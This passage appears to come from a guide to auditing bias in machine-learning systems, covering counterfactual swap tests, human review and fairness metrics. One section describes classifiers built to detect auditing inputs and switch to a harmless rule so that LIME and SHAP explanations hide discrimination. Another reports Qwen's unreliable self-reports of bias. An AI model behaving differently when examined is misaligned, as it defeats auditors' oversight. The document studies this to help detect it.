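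The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that hair length affects the results than that skin tone has no effect. It also tested the researchers' own classifiers, so it cannot show why the commercial systems in *Gender Shades* failed. Whatever the cause, those systems made more errors on the photographs of dark-skinned women.

### Face recognition

Synthetic faces are harder to use for testing face recognition, which decides whether two photographs show the same person. A generated face has no true identity, so it is unclear when a match is correct. Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, relied on human judgement. They generated 600 faces, evenly split between men and women and between Black, East Asian and White people, and varied each one's pose, lighting, age and expression. This produced 48,000 pairs of images. Nine people rated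 each pair, and the researchers averaged the ratings after dropping the two highest and two lowest.

All three research models tested made the fewest errors on White faces. One model did much worse on Black women when the pose varied, and all three did worst on Black men when age varied.

The generator might have made faces in some groups look too much alike, which would cause errors in any recognition model. People's judgements of similarity did not differ significantly between groups, which is evidence against this. The raters may have used hairstyles to identify people, but removing the hair from the images gave similar trends. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the raters may not have come from a wide range of countries, which matters because people recognise faces from their own group more easily.

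*CounterFace* (2024) extends this approach to 20 attributes and eight demographic groups. It criticises earlier synthetic datasets for varying only a few attributes and checking only those when verifying the edits. This is why the earrings went unmeasured.

### A counterfactual test for chest X-ray models

Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging*, developed a test of whether a disease classifier's output depends on a patient's self-reported race. It assumes that an X-ray *x* comes from two separate ingredients:

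x = g(a, z)

Here *a* is race, *z* is everything else, such as anatomy, disease and the settings of the machine, and *g* is the process that combines them into an image. The test has four steps:

1. A network compresses the X-ray into a code.
2. Another network shifts the code to remove information about race, which leaves an estimate of *z*.
3. A diffusion model uses this code to generate an Asian, a Black and a White version of the X-ray.
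4. The disease classifier processes all the versions, and a paired t-test checks whether its output depends on the race used to generate them.

The researchers tried the test on classifiers for simulated data and two real X-ray datasets, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. They called a classifier biased if changing race (or, in the simulation, an invented attribute) altered its expected prediction in more than 20% of cases.

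| | Classifiers tested | Biased classifiers flagged | Other classifiers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated data | 1,000 | 96.1% | 22.0% |
| CheXpert | 100 | 96.3% | 15.3% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 100 | 95.7% | 14.7% |

Ma and colleagues count the last column as false alarms. This is probably too harsh, because that column includes classifiers whose predictions changed in, say, 15% of cases, and flagging those is arguably correct.

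The detection rates for real X-rays are weaker evidence than those from the simulation, where the researchers knew the true effect of changing the attribute. That effect is unknown for real patients, so they sorted the classifiers into biased and unbiased using a substitute measure that relies on the same estimate of *z* as the test. If that estimate is wrong, both the test and the measure used to evaluate it could be wrong.

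To check the split, the team used simple classifiers to predict race from the code. Their AUROC was 0.79 to 0.89 before step 2 and only 0.50 to 0.55 afterwards, where 0.50 is chance. A separate network recognised the intended race in 89% to 94% of the generated X-rays. Another network could barely tell generated X-rays from real ones, with an AUROC of at most 0.58, though this check used only healthy patients.

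If the split fails, the test can be wrong in either direction. Information about race left in *z* could make the three versions too similar and let a biased classifier pass. The generator could also add something that looks like disease and make a fair classifier fail.

The split is especially doubtful when a disease is more common in one group. A code that fully recorded the disease would then also reveal something about race, so removing every trace of race may remove some signs of disease. The generator might replace them with whatever is typical of the requested race. A fair classifier would then change its prediction because the X-ray shows a different amount of disease. None of the checks above would reliably detect this, so radiologists should compare the signs of disease in the different versions without knowing which race was requested for each.

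### Causal and statistical editing

*To do(x) or not to do(x)* (Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas, 2026) compares three ways to decide what else should change when one attribute is edited. Fixed editing keeps all the other listed attributes at their original values. Statistical editing changes whatever is correlated with the edited attribute. Causal editing changes only what the edited attribute affects.

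For chest X-rays, the researchers assumed that age affects the chance of fluid around the lungs, and that both affect lung size. Adding or removing fluid should therefore leave the patient's age alone, and changing lung size should leave both age and fluid alone. The table shows how far these attributes moved anyway:

| Edit | Unintended change | Fixed | Statistical | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
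| Fluid | Age, in years | 3.5 | 9.7 | 3.8 |
| Lung size | Age, in years | 3.7 | 10.6 | 3.8 |
| Lung size | Fluid wrongly added or removed | 32% | 56% | 31% |

Much of the age shift under fixed and causal editing is probably due to imprecise edits, since edits meant to change age also missed their target by about three years. The errors for fluid are more worrying, because even the better methods got fluid wrong in nearly a third of cases.

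The same problem would affect a test for sex bias. If the women in the training X-rays were older than the men, statistical editing would tend to make a man's X-ray look older when changing it to a woman's. A classifier might then predict more disease because of age, and the checker would attribute the increase to sex. Causal editing would leave age unchanged because sex doesn't affect it. It would still change lung size if the causal graph showed that sex affects it, whereas fixed editing would not.

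Causal editing loses its advantage if the graph is wrong. When Ibrahim and colleagues reversed the arrows in a graph for images of coloured digits, causal editing did as badly as the worse of the other two methods in every comparison. They suggest fixed or statistical editing when the true graph is uncertain. However, they studied these methods for generating extra training data and had not yet used them to test finished models.

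Fixed editing seems safer for a bias test when the causal graph is uncertain, because it aims to change only one attribute. A checker who wants to include the effects of sex on the body can run causal editing with several plausible graphs and report whether the result depends on the graph used.

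## What human reviewers find and miss

Human review can mean reading individual decisions, interpreting fairness metrics or explanations, approving or overriding a model's recommendations as they arrive, or using a product and complaining when it goes wrong. People are much better at some of these tasks than others, so an employer's claim that "humans check the model" means little without details of what they check and how.

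### Reading individual cases

Suppose a recruiter at the invented company reads 20 of the 268 rejected applications from Group B, chosen at random. According to the swap test, 18 of the 268 would have led to an invitation with Group A's markers. The chance that the sample contains none of these is:

C(250,20) / C(268,20) = 0.24

About a quarter of such reviews would include no affected application. The recruiter would have to read 40 applications to reduce that chance to 5%.

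Even when reviewing an application affected by bias, the recruiter would probably not recognise it. The application might show modest experience and a few weak answers, so the rejection would look reasonable. The evidence of bias is that the same application got an invitation under a different name, and nobody can see that without both versions.

Comparing rejected applicants from both groups can mislead reviewers. The network rejects a larger share of the qualified people in Group B, but because that group has a lower base rate, qualified people make up less of its rejections. They are 30 of the 268 people rejected in Group B, compared with 100 of the 500 in Group A. A reviewer who could recognise every qualified person would find about two in a sample of 20 rejected applicants from Group B and about four in a sample of 20 from Group A, and might wrongly conclude that the network is harsher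 on Group A. The company could avoid this mistake by sampling from the qualified applicants in each group instead of from the rejections.

Reading cases is more useful for finding problems that nobody thought to measure. A recruiter might notice that the software lost half the text of every two-column résumé, or that several rejected applicants trained abroad. A nurse reading the files of patients who narrowly missed qualifying for the care-management programme might have asked why such sick people had such low scores. These are only hunches, but a checker can then count how often each suspected problem occurs in each group.

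### Reading fairness metrics

A dashboard saves people from reading cases one at a time, but they have to understand its numbers. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, tested this with FairAware, a dashboard that shows how an algorithm for suggesting vacancies treats different groups of job seekers. The researchers generated 10,000 candidates and built in biases by age, gender and language fluency, so they could check people's answers. For each group, FairAware displayed four metrics:

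- how far the group's rate of suggestions was from the average
- its impact ratio
- its flip rate
- how often similar candidates got the same result

It also combined these into one fairness score, with weights that users could change.

After a tutorial, 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers each chose an attribute, such as gender, and tried to name the group that fared worst. Of the 70 participants, 42 were right. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically naming the attribute instead of the group, and 14 gave wrong or overly vague answers.

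They understood the numbers less well. On a test about the metrics and the combined score, the median result was 39.6% before the tasks and 43.2% afterwards. Time spent on the task predicted who would find the right group, but these test results did not. The HR employees did no better than the job seekers. People who were already familiar with fairness metrics felt they understood the dashboard better (a correlation of 0.51), but their test results were only slightly higher, if at all (0.20).

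The main page displayed the groups with the worst scores, so people could find the right group without understanding the metrics. Finding the group is enough to flag a possible problem, but not to decide which metric should count most or whether a gap is acceptable.

Specialists can also get these metrics backwards. Verheyden and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks a high impact ratio means the algorithm is fair. They present this as a possible misunderstanding, but it is roughly correct by the researchers' own definition.

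They recommend putting short questions into such dashboards, such as whether the fairness score would rise or fall if one group's results got worse. This seems an easy precaution, and better than asking people whether they feel confident. The participants had only about 17 minutes with the tasks, and nothing depended on their answers, so trained staff with more time might do better.

### Explanations that highlight words

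An explanation method estimates how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. For text, it scores each word. One simple method, occlusion, hides a word and records how much the prediction changes. Other methods use gradients or the attention weights that control how much a network draws on each word. If the word "Muslim" gets a high score whenever a model labels a comment toxic, a reviewer has reason to suspect religious bias.

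In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested 16 variants of these explanation methods on models that detect hate speech. To measure bias independently of the explanations, they swapped the words that name a group and recorded how much the predicted probability changed. A useful explanation should give group words high scores in texts where the swap causes a large change.

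The best methods did this fairly well. For race, the correlation between the two reached 0.66 for BERT, an older language model, and 0.32 for the newer Qwen3-4B. The worst methods had correlations close to zero. The researchers also split 4,000 of Qwen's predictions in half by the scores one gradient method gave to race words. Swapping those words moved the probability by an average of 5.0 percentage points in the higher-scoring half and 0.1 points in the other.

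Asking Qwen whether bias had influenced its answers worked much worse. It answered "yes" for only 86 of the 4,000 predictions, and swapping race words affected those 86 less than the rest.

The explanations were unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models. Wang and colleagues ranked the models by the average score an explanation gave to group words, then compared this with a ranking based on new swap tests. No explanation method consistently did as well as running swaps on a few hundred other texts. They suggest that training a model to be less biased may also change the distribution of explanation scores, so the same score can mean different things in two models.

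A checker who can run a swap test should usually start with it, because it measures the effect directly. Scoring the group words instead would still require a list of them. Explanations might be more useful for finding proxies that are not on any list, such as a hobby or a street name, but this study did not test that.

The researchers also checked whether explanations help people. Six annotators looked at explanations for 48 texts and rated, from 1 to 5, how much each prediction seemed to rely on racial bias. They also rated how easy the explanation was to interpret. "Size only" means the explanation showed how strongly a word affected the prediction but not in which direction.

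| Explanation method | Correlation between people's bias ratings and measured bias | Ease of interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, size only | 0.43 | 2.9 |
| Attention | 0.40 | 2.3 |
| Occlusion, with direction | 0.34 | 2.8 |
| KernelSHAP, which hides many combinations of words | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Gradient times input, size only | 0.12 | 3.2 |
| Gradient times input, with direction | −0.08 | 2.4 |

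The method that people found easiest to interpret was one of the least helpful for finding bias. The test used so few texts that the differences among the better methods could easily be due to chance. The annotators never rated bias without seeing an explanation, so the test cannot show whether explanations improved their judgement.

### Models built to fool an explanation

A dishonest developer can build a biased model whose explanations make it look harmless. Slack and colleagues showed this in 2020 with LIME and SHAP, two popular explanation methods. Both methods alter an input many times and measure how the output changes, but the altered inputs often look unlike real data. The researchers trained a detector to recognise them. Their models applied a discriminatory rule to real people, such as deciding by race alone, but switched to a harmless rule whenever the detector recognised an altered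 input, so the explanations described the harmless rule.

Swap tests are harder to game in this way, because a well-made copy looks like any other application. An auditor can also compare the model's answers during the audit with its logged decisions about the same people.

Wang and colleagues studied a milder case, in which developers train a model to rely less on group words without intending to deceive anyone. Occlusion and several gradient methods still flagged the remaining biased predictions, but attention became much less reliable.

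### Overseeing live decisions

Many employers expect staff to catch a biased recommendation before it affects anyone. Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems. Developers will have to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether awareness is enough. They also point out that the Act places the duty to enable this awareness on the developer, although some causes of automation bias lie in the organisation that uses the system.

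A European Commission experiment in 2023 tested whether professionals would resist a discriminatory AI. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describe how it worked:

1. In Italy and Germany, 528 members of the public acted as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for work, and decided how much of a loan to pay back.
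2. The researchers trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.
3. Each of 1,411 HR and banking professionals chose between two applicants 12 times. Of these professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 had a fair one and 477 had a generic one. They earned more if an applicant they had chosen performed well.

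The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned its users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but these users followed it as readily as others followed the fair AI. Without AI, the professionals had favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. The gender gap disappeared when they used the fair AI, but those using the generic AI favoured men over women. The preference for Germans remained even with the fair AI.

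When an AI clearly rated one applicant higher, the professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. Their own preferences, which tended to favour their own nationality, influenced their choices about as much with an AI as without one. They therefore let through some of the generic AI's bias and added their own bias to decisions made with the fair AI. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

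People followed the AI much more closely in a résumé experiment led by the University of Washington. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people complete 1,526 screening rounds for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Names and memberships signalled the candidates' race. All the candidates were men, and earlier raters had judged their work histories similar in quality.

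The simulated AI recommended candidates with no bias, a moderate bias based on real models, or an extreme bias in which it recommended candidates of only one race. Participants who had no AI, or an unbiased one, chose White and other candidates at equal rates. With a biased AI, they favoured the same group as the AI up to 90% of the time. Some were influenced even though they considered its recommendations poor. Wilson told HR Dive that people accepted the AI's biases unless the biases were obvious.

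The candidates were about equally good, so participants lost little by using the AI's recommendation as a tie-breaker. The experiment doesn't show that they would have followed a recommendation to choose a clearly worse candidate. But a small bias in a real network also matters most for applicants close to the threshold, where a recruiter has little reason to reject its recommendation.

Experts with detailed files may be harder to sway. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university. For each application, admissions officers saw a score from one of two similarly accurate models, chosen at random. The models put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, but getting the more favourable score did not noticeably raise an applicant's chance of admission.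 Officers like these would probably let little of a model's bias affect their decisions, although the experiment does not show whether those decisions were fair.

### A field experiment in child protection

The most encouraging evidence for human oversight comes from a trial at a child protection agency in the United States, reported in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026). Teams of about five social workers there decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In the trial, which had a sample of 4,681, the researchers randomly chose which families' cases came with a score from 1 to 20 predicting the child's risk of removal to foster care within two years. Teams could ignore the score, but they consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions where they had access to it.

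Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams had access to the score, although the overall rate of investigation did not change. Teams with the score investigated low-risk Black children significantly less often, at rates similar to those for other low-risk children, and the researchers detected no offsetting increase in harm. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, gender and income fell by about half, but these reductions were not statistically significant. Only 4% of the children were Black.

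The agency could not legally or practically let the algorithm decide alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if it had. They concluded that the teams with the score probably did better than the algorithm alone would have, both at protecting children and at limiting disparities. Letting the algorithm decide alone would probably have led to more disproportionate investigation of Hispanic and low-income families. The randomised trial is strong evidence that the score helped the teams, but the evidence that the teams improved on the algorithm is weaker because it depends on a simulation.

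### Why oversight helps in some settings

Much of the difference between these results is probably because some reviewers had information that the model lacked. The child protection score came from past welfare records, while the teams also knew the details of the new allegation. Their notes suggest that the score helped them concentrate on family structure and recent changes, which it did not cover. The professionals in the Commission's experiment saw only the characteristics that the generic AI had already used, and the people screening résumés had little information to tell the candidates apart. Without extra information, reviewers can correct a bias only if they know its direction and rough size.

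Reviewers can also use their discretion in a biased way. Lee and colleagues cite two studies with opposite results. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child protection staff departed from an algorithm in ways that reduced the gap in investigation rates between Black and White children from 20% to 9%. In Kentucky, judges were more likely to override a bail recommendation with harsher conditions when the defendant was Black, which increased the racial gap in detention. Working in groups may help, since Grimon and Mills found that the score improved equity more when larger teams used it.

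Warnings have had mixed results. The warning in the Commission's experiment did not make people follow the generic AI less than the fair one. In the résumé experiment, some participants first took an implicit association test, which measured how quickly they connected race with social status. Taking the test first increased their selection of candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes by 13%. The researchers did not test whether this effect lasts.

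*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) appears to show that a warning about a specific AI reduces bias. The researchers asked 48 Americans with no special expertise to grant or deny parole to invented candidates. Participants decided some cases alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with both a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The recommendations and charts were simulated. The researchers calculated how much each person's accuracy differed between Black and White candidates, ignoring which group was judged more accurately so that opposite biases would not cancel out.

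The average difference fell sharply, but it would have done so even if nobody were biased. Participants made 8, 16 and 32 decisions in the three conditions, and chance produces larger differences when there are fewer decisions. The last column below shows the average difference to expect from people who are right 60% of the time for both races, which was about the accuracy in the study.

| | Decisions per person | Reported difference in percentage points | Difference expected from chance alone |
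|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 26.6 | 27 |
| AI recommendation | 16 | 16.7 | 19 |
| Recommendation and bias chart | 32 | 11.1 | 14 |

Daish and colleagues say that a simulation before the study found no significant effect of the unequal batches, but this calculation suggests that the batches could explain the whole decline. The charts may still have helped, but to find out, the researchers would need to give people the same number of decisions in each condition.

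### How users noticed Twitter's image cropping

Users sometimes find a bias that a company's own tests missed. Twitter used a neural network to crop large images for previews. The network predicted which part of an image people would look at first, and the preview centred on that point. In September 2020, a White user posted a screenshot to show that another company's video software had failed to recognise a Black colleague's face. The user then noticed that Twitter's preview had cropped the colleague out.

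Other users ran their own tests. The best-known test used tall images with Barack Obama at one end and Senator Mitch McConnell at the other, and the preview showed McConnell whoever was at the top. These tests were persuasive because anyone could repeat them. But users chose the examples themselves, and the most striking ones spread furthest, so nobody could tell from them how often the network preferred White faces.

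Twitter replied that it had tested the network before release and found no evidence of racial or gender bias. That test had compared faces from two groups at a time, with 200 comparisons for each pair of groups. The company then ran a larger one, which its researchers Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra published in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021). They joined photographs of two celebrities from different groups and recorded which person the network would centre on. With demographic parity, each group would win half the time. Twitter reported these differences from parity:

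| Comparison | Group favoured | Difference from parity |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 8% |
| White and Black people | White people | 4% |
| White and Black women | White women | 7% |
| White and Black men | White men | 2% |

The first test may have been too small to detect the difference. If a 4% difference means that White people won 54% of the comparisons, a test with 200 comparisons would detect it only about a fifth of the time.

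Users had also complained that the crops focused on women's bodies. The researchers found that about 3 in 100 images of each sex were cropped around something other than the head, usually something like the number on a sports shirt. They argued that these rates were not enough to judge the cropping, because automatic cropping takes away people's choice about how to present themselves. In 2021 Twitter began showing most images uncropped in its mobile apps.

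Job applicants can't investigate a network the way Twitter's users did, because each applicant sees only one decision about one application. The number of complaints is also a poor measure of bias, since people who don't know that a network rejected them have no reason to complain. Each complaint can still help an employer look for bias. The employer should keep the application, the decision and the model version, then run a swap test on that application and similar ones.

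### Designing a review panel

People are most useful where an automated test leaves a question open. The company's swap test found 22 applications whose decision changed with the markers, but it could not say whether the changed words mattered to the job. A name does not, but membership of a professional association might. A panel could examine this as follows:

1. Mix the 22 pairs with 22 others whose decisions stayed the same.
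2. Show both versions of each application side by side, in random order and without the network's decisions.
3. Ask at least three reviewers, working separately, whether any difference between the versions is relevant to the job.
4. Compare their answers, then reveal the network's decisions and discuss the disagreements.

The unchanged pairs keep reviewers from assuming that every pair contains a problem. If the panel finds no relevant difference in most of the 22 changed pairs, the company has no good reason for those changes.

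The reviewers may have the same bias as the network. To check, the company can show each application to half the reviewers with Group A's markers and to the other half with Group B's, and ask whether to invite the person. If the same applications get more invitations with Group A's markers, the panel is a poor safeguard for Group B.

The company should also measure how well reviewers agree, but simple percentages can be misleading. Suppose two reviewers each examine 100 cases and flag 10 as unfair, but only 4 of the flagged cases are the same. They agree on 88 cases, the 4 that both flagged and the 84 that neither did. Most of this agreement arises because both reviewers rarely flag anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

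κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so κ = (0.88 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Because 0.33 is low, the company should write clearer instructions and try again. A high kappa would show that the reviewers are consistent, but they could still all miss the same problem.

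Planted cases can reveal what human reviewers miss. Airport security software inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags to test whether screeners notice. An employer can give recruiters invented applications with recommendations it knows are wrong. Suppose recruiters overturn 16 of 20 planted rejections of strong applicants from Group A, but only 12 of 20 from Group B. They missed 30% of the errors overall, but the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.17). The employer would need about 80 planted cases from each group to detect a gap that large with 80% power. It must also remove the planted cases before they take an interview place from a real applicant.

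Finally, the company should record every real override along with the applicant's group, and compare both the network's recommendations and the final decisions between groups. Otherwise it could remove a bias from the network without noticing that recruiters' overrides had reintroduced it.

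## When the methods disagree

A manager at the invented company could defend the network, and a critic could attack it, with correct figures from the same audit:

| Check | Result | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 50% in Group A, 33% in Group B | under 0.00000001 |
| True positive rate | 80% and 75% | 0.23 |
| False positive rate | 20% and 15% | 0.08 |
| Pass rate among invited people | 80% and 68.2% | 0.004 |
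| Qualified people, by group and age | 60% of older members of Group B invited, 81% of everyone else | 0.0001 |
| Group B's markers replaced with Group A's | 18 people gain an invitation and 4 lose one, a net effect of 3.5 points | 0.004 |

The critic would start with the selection rates. The manager could reply that the gap for qualified people might be due to chance, and that people invited from Group B pass the skills test less often, as if they had faced a lower standard for being invited.

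### Splitting the 17-point gap

Suppose the network had Group A's error rates in both groups. It would then invite this share of Group B:

0.30 × 80% + 0.70 × 20% = 38%

The network selects 50% of Group A and 33% of Group B, a gap of 17 points. If it invited members of both groups equally often when they had the same test result, Group B's rate would be 38%. The remaining 12-point gap would be due to a smaller share of Group B being qualified. The other 5 points arise because the network invites members of Group B less often than members of Group A with the same test result.

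The different base rates also explain the low pass rate among people invited from Group B. If Group B had Group A's error rates, its pass rate would be even lower, so the low rate is not a sign of leniency toward Group B.

A checker could instead apply Group B's error rates to Group A. The split is the same here, because the gap is 5 points for both qualified and unqualified people. If the gap were 10 points for qualified people and zero for unqualified people, lower invitation rates would account for 3 points using Group B's mix of applicants and 5 points using Group A's. The checker should therefore state which mix they used.

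Combining qualified and unqualified people also strengthens the evidence. Neither error gap was significant alone, but the combined 5-point gap had a p-value of 0.035 and a 95% interval of about 0.4 to 9.6 points. The company didn't plan this test in advance, so it should repeat the test on new applicants.

The 12-point figure is only as reliable as the skills test. Suppose again that 60 members of Group B could do the job but failed the test. The group's true base rate would be 45%, and applying Group A's error rates to Group B would give a selection rate of 0.45 × 80% + 0.55 × 20% = 47%. Only 3 of the 17 points would then come from base rates, and the other 14 would come from lower invitation rates for equally capable people.

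### Why the swap effect is not part of the 5 points

The 5 points come from comparing different people with the same test result, while the 3.5 points come from comparing the same applications with different markers. Dividing 3.5 by 5 therefore doesn't show that names and club memberships explain 70% of the unequal treatment.

The effect of the swap on qualified people depends on who gets the 14 extra invitations. If all 14 went to qualified people, the network would invite 104 of the 120 in Group B, or 87%, above Group A's 80%. If all 14 went to unqualified people, Group B's true positive rate would stay at 75% and the gap for qualified people would not change.

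Influences on the network's decisions can also partly offset each other. If the network treated qualified people in Group B as it treats those of the same age in Group A, it would invite 14 more older people and 8 fewer younger people from Group B. The net shortfall of 6 out of 120 is the 5-point gap for qualified people. Similarly, names could lower Group B's invitation rate by 8 points while a hobby common in the group raised it by 3. The effect of swapping names would then be larger than the gap it is supposed to be part of.

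The company should sort the 22 changed applications by age and test result. If most of the 18 gains went to older qualified people, the names may signal age as well as group, and the age finding and the swap finding could be the same problem. If not, the company should look for another cause in older applicants' text. In the meantime, it can stop the network from using names, since it doesn't need labels to know that names are irrelevant to the job.

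### Fewer flips without a smaller gap

A developer might expect that training a network to ignore the protected attribute would also shrink the gap between groups. Jung and colleagues tested this on photographs, using the edited pairs mentioned earlier. They made the pairs as follows:

1. They chose 720 test photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and 632 from another collection, LFW, with equal numbers of men and women. The classifiers had to recognise blond hair in CelebA and smiles in LFW.
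2. A diffusion model edited each photograph on the instruction to turn the woman into a man, or the man into a woman.
3. Five people judged each pair against a list of nine features related to sex, such as facial hair, jawline and hairline. They also allowed changes in make-up, because the editor tended to remove it.
4. The researchers kept the pairs that at least three of the five judged correct, which left 230 from CelebA and 144 from LFW.

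Five other people checked the remaining pairs and found that the person's sex had changed as intended in 97% of the CelebA pairs and 99% of the LFW pairs, and that hair colour and smiles had stayed the same in about 96% and 94%. But the CelebA filter had rejected 80% of the edits that began with a man and 57% of those that began with a woman. About two-thirds of the remaining CelebA pairs therefore turn a woman into a man, and the flip rate mostly measures the effect of that change.

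The researchers measured the flip rate on these pairs. On the original test photographs they measured the equalised-odds gap, which is the difference between men and women in the true positive rate or the false positive rate, whichever is larger. They trained each kind of classifier four times and averaged the results:

| Training method | CelebA flip rate | CelebA gap in points | LFW flip rate | LFW gap in points |
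|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.3% | 47.1 | 18.1% | 7.7 |
| Edited copies added to the training data | 4.7% | 44.7 | 12.2% | 7.9 |
| Counterfactual pairing | 2.5% | 51.0 | 9.2% | 8.7 |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | 4.4% | 13.2 | 7.9% | 1.9 |

Counterfactual pairing penalises the network during training whenever its outputs for a photograph and the edited copy differ. On CelebA, this cut the flip rate by three-quarters, while the gap rose by about 4 points. The rise could be chance, since the gap had a standard deviation of 5.6 points across the four ordinary runs, but the gap did not fall along with the flip rate.

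The gap on CelebA is probably so large because few of the men in it are blond. A network can learn to treat signs of being male as evidence against blond hair, and then misclassify many blond men.

Text classifiers can show the same pattern. In the hate-speech study by Wang and colleagues, training a classifier on texts with swapped identity words reduced the effect of swapping race words on its predictions but widened the gap in false positives between races.

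### How hair length kept the gap open

Jung and colleagues explain the result with a feature, such as hair length, that is correlated with sex but not caused by the features the editor changed. Women in the photographs usually have longer hair, but a beard or a jawline doesn't determine hair length, so a correct edit leaves it unchanged. A classifier that relies on hair length will give the same answer before and after the edit, yet still treat men and women differently.

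Their theorem limits how large the gap can be for a classifier that never responds to the edit. Let *t* be the parts of the image that reveal the true label, and let *h* and *h′* be any two hair lengths. For people with the same label *y*:

|P(ŷ = 1 | y, woman) − P(ŷ = 1 | y, man)| ≤ average over t of the largest |P(ŷ = 1 | t, h) − P(ŷ = 1 | t, h′)|

The gap can't be larger than the biggest change that altering hair length could cause in the prediction, averaged over people with that label.

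Suppose a classifier ignores faces and recognises blond hair in 80% of blond people with long hair and 30% of those with short hair. If 90% of the blond women and 10% of the blond men have long hair, the true positive rates are:

- Women: 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75%
- Men: 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 30% = 35%

The gap is 40 points, within the theorem's limit of 50, and no decision flips when someone edits the face. If the classifier also ignored hair length, the limit and the gap would both be zero. The theorem gives only a worst case, so a classifier that relies heavily on hair length could still have a small gap if men and women wore their hair at similar lengths.

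To check whether this had happened on CelebA, the researchers edited hair length in 160 test photographs. They painted over part of each picture by hand, using the hair's colour to lengthen the hair or the background's colour to shorten it, then used a diffusion model to make the result look realistic. The edits flipped 15.3% of predictions after ordinary training and 20.4% after counterfactual pairing. Discouraging the network from using the face apparently made it rely more on the hair.

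That difference amounts to only about eight photographs, so a second experiment matters more. The team sorted small pictures of animals and vehicles into two classes and added two kinds of visual distortion, one standing in for sex and the other for hair length, so that they could control how strongly the two were correlated. Counterfactual pairing kept the flip rate low throughout, but the equalised-odds gap grew as the correlation became stronger.

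Whether sex affects hair length also depends on what "sex" includes. The shape of a person's jaw doesn't affect the length of their hair, but boys and girls grow up with different expectations about how to wear it. If the causal model included those expectations, the edit would change the hair along with the face, and the classifier in the example above would fail the counterfactual test too. The two checks disagree partly because the editor kept the hair fixed, when another checker might have changed it.

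### Reducing both

The last method in the results table, counterfactual knowledge distillation, lowered both measures. An ordinary classifier acts as a teacher for a new one:

1. The teacher processes a photograph and its edited copy.
2. The software averages the teacher's internal outputs for the two.
3. The new classifier learns to produce that average for both versions, while also learning the task and keeping its own outputs for the two versions similar.

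Averaging should remove much of the teacher's response to sex. The new classifier also learns the teacher's weaker reliance on hair length, and the hair edit flipped only 10.9% of its predictions. Accuracy fell from 95.5% to 93.1% on CelebA and from 90.9% to 89.3% on LFW.

The method depends on a suitable teacher. When the teacher had also been trained with counterfactual pairing, the CelebA gap was 34.5 points instead of 13.2, and the LFW gap was 9.3 points, larger than after ordinary training.

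Closing the gap does not reliably stop the flips either. One method designed to equalise error rates cut the LFW gap from 7.7 to 2.2 points but lowered the flip rate only from 18.1% to 16.1%. On CelebA, the same method more than halved both. So a developer who has corrected one kind of bias has to measure the other again.

Jung and colleagues also suggest a way to find attributes like hair length. The checker trains simple classifiers to predict attributes from the network's internal features, then looks for those that are both easy to predict and strongly correlated with the protected attribute. On CelebA, hair length, fringes and hats met both conditions. Pale skin was also correlated with sex, but the simple classifier could barely detect it, so the network probably wasn't relying on it.

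### When the two kinds of fairness coincide

Work on tabular data had suggested a closer link between counterfactual and group tests. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, identify three faults in data and the group metric that matches counterfactual fairness under each:

- **Measurement error:** the group affects how the label is recorded. For example, the police may record more crimes by one group although both commit equally many. Counterfactual fairness then matches demographic parity.
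- **Selection on the label:** both the group and the true outcome affect who enters the data. Laboratory records, for example, may over-represent both sick people and rich people. The match is equalised odds.
- **Selection on the inputs:** the group and the model's inputs affect who enters the data, as when a bank has records only for people whose finances led them to apply there. The match is calibration, which here means that people who get the same decision are equally likely to be truly positive, whatever their group.

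A counterfactually fair model can use only features that the group doesn't affect. With measurement error, those features are unrelated to the group, so selection rates are equal. With selection on the label, they become related to the group only through the label, so they are unrelated to it among people with the same label, and error rates are equal. With selection on the inputs, the label is related to the group only through the features the model uses, so people who get the same decision are equally likely to have a given label in each group.

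Anthis and Veitch tested this on census data with an invented protected attribute. They introduced each fault in turn and built a counterfactually fair model by averaging the predictions that an ordinary model would make if the person belonged to each group. The table gives the size of the remaining gaps in percentage points:

| Fault in the data | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | Calibration |
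|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 0.1 | 9.1 | 81.6 |
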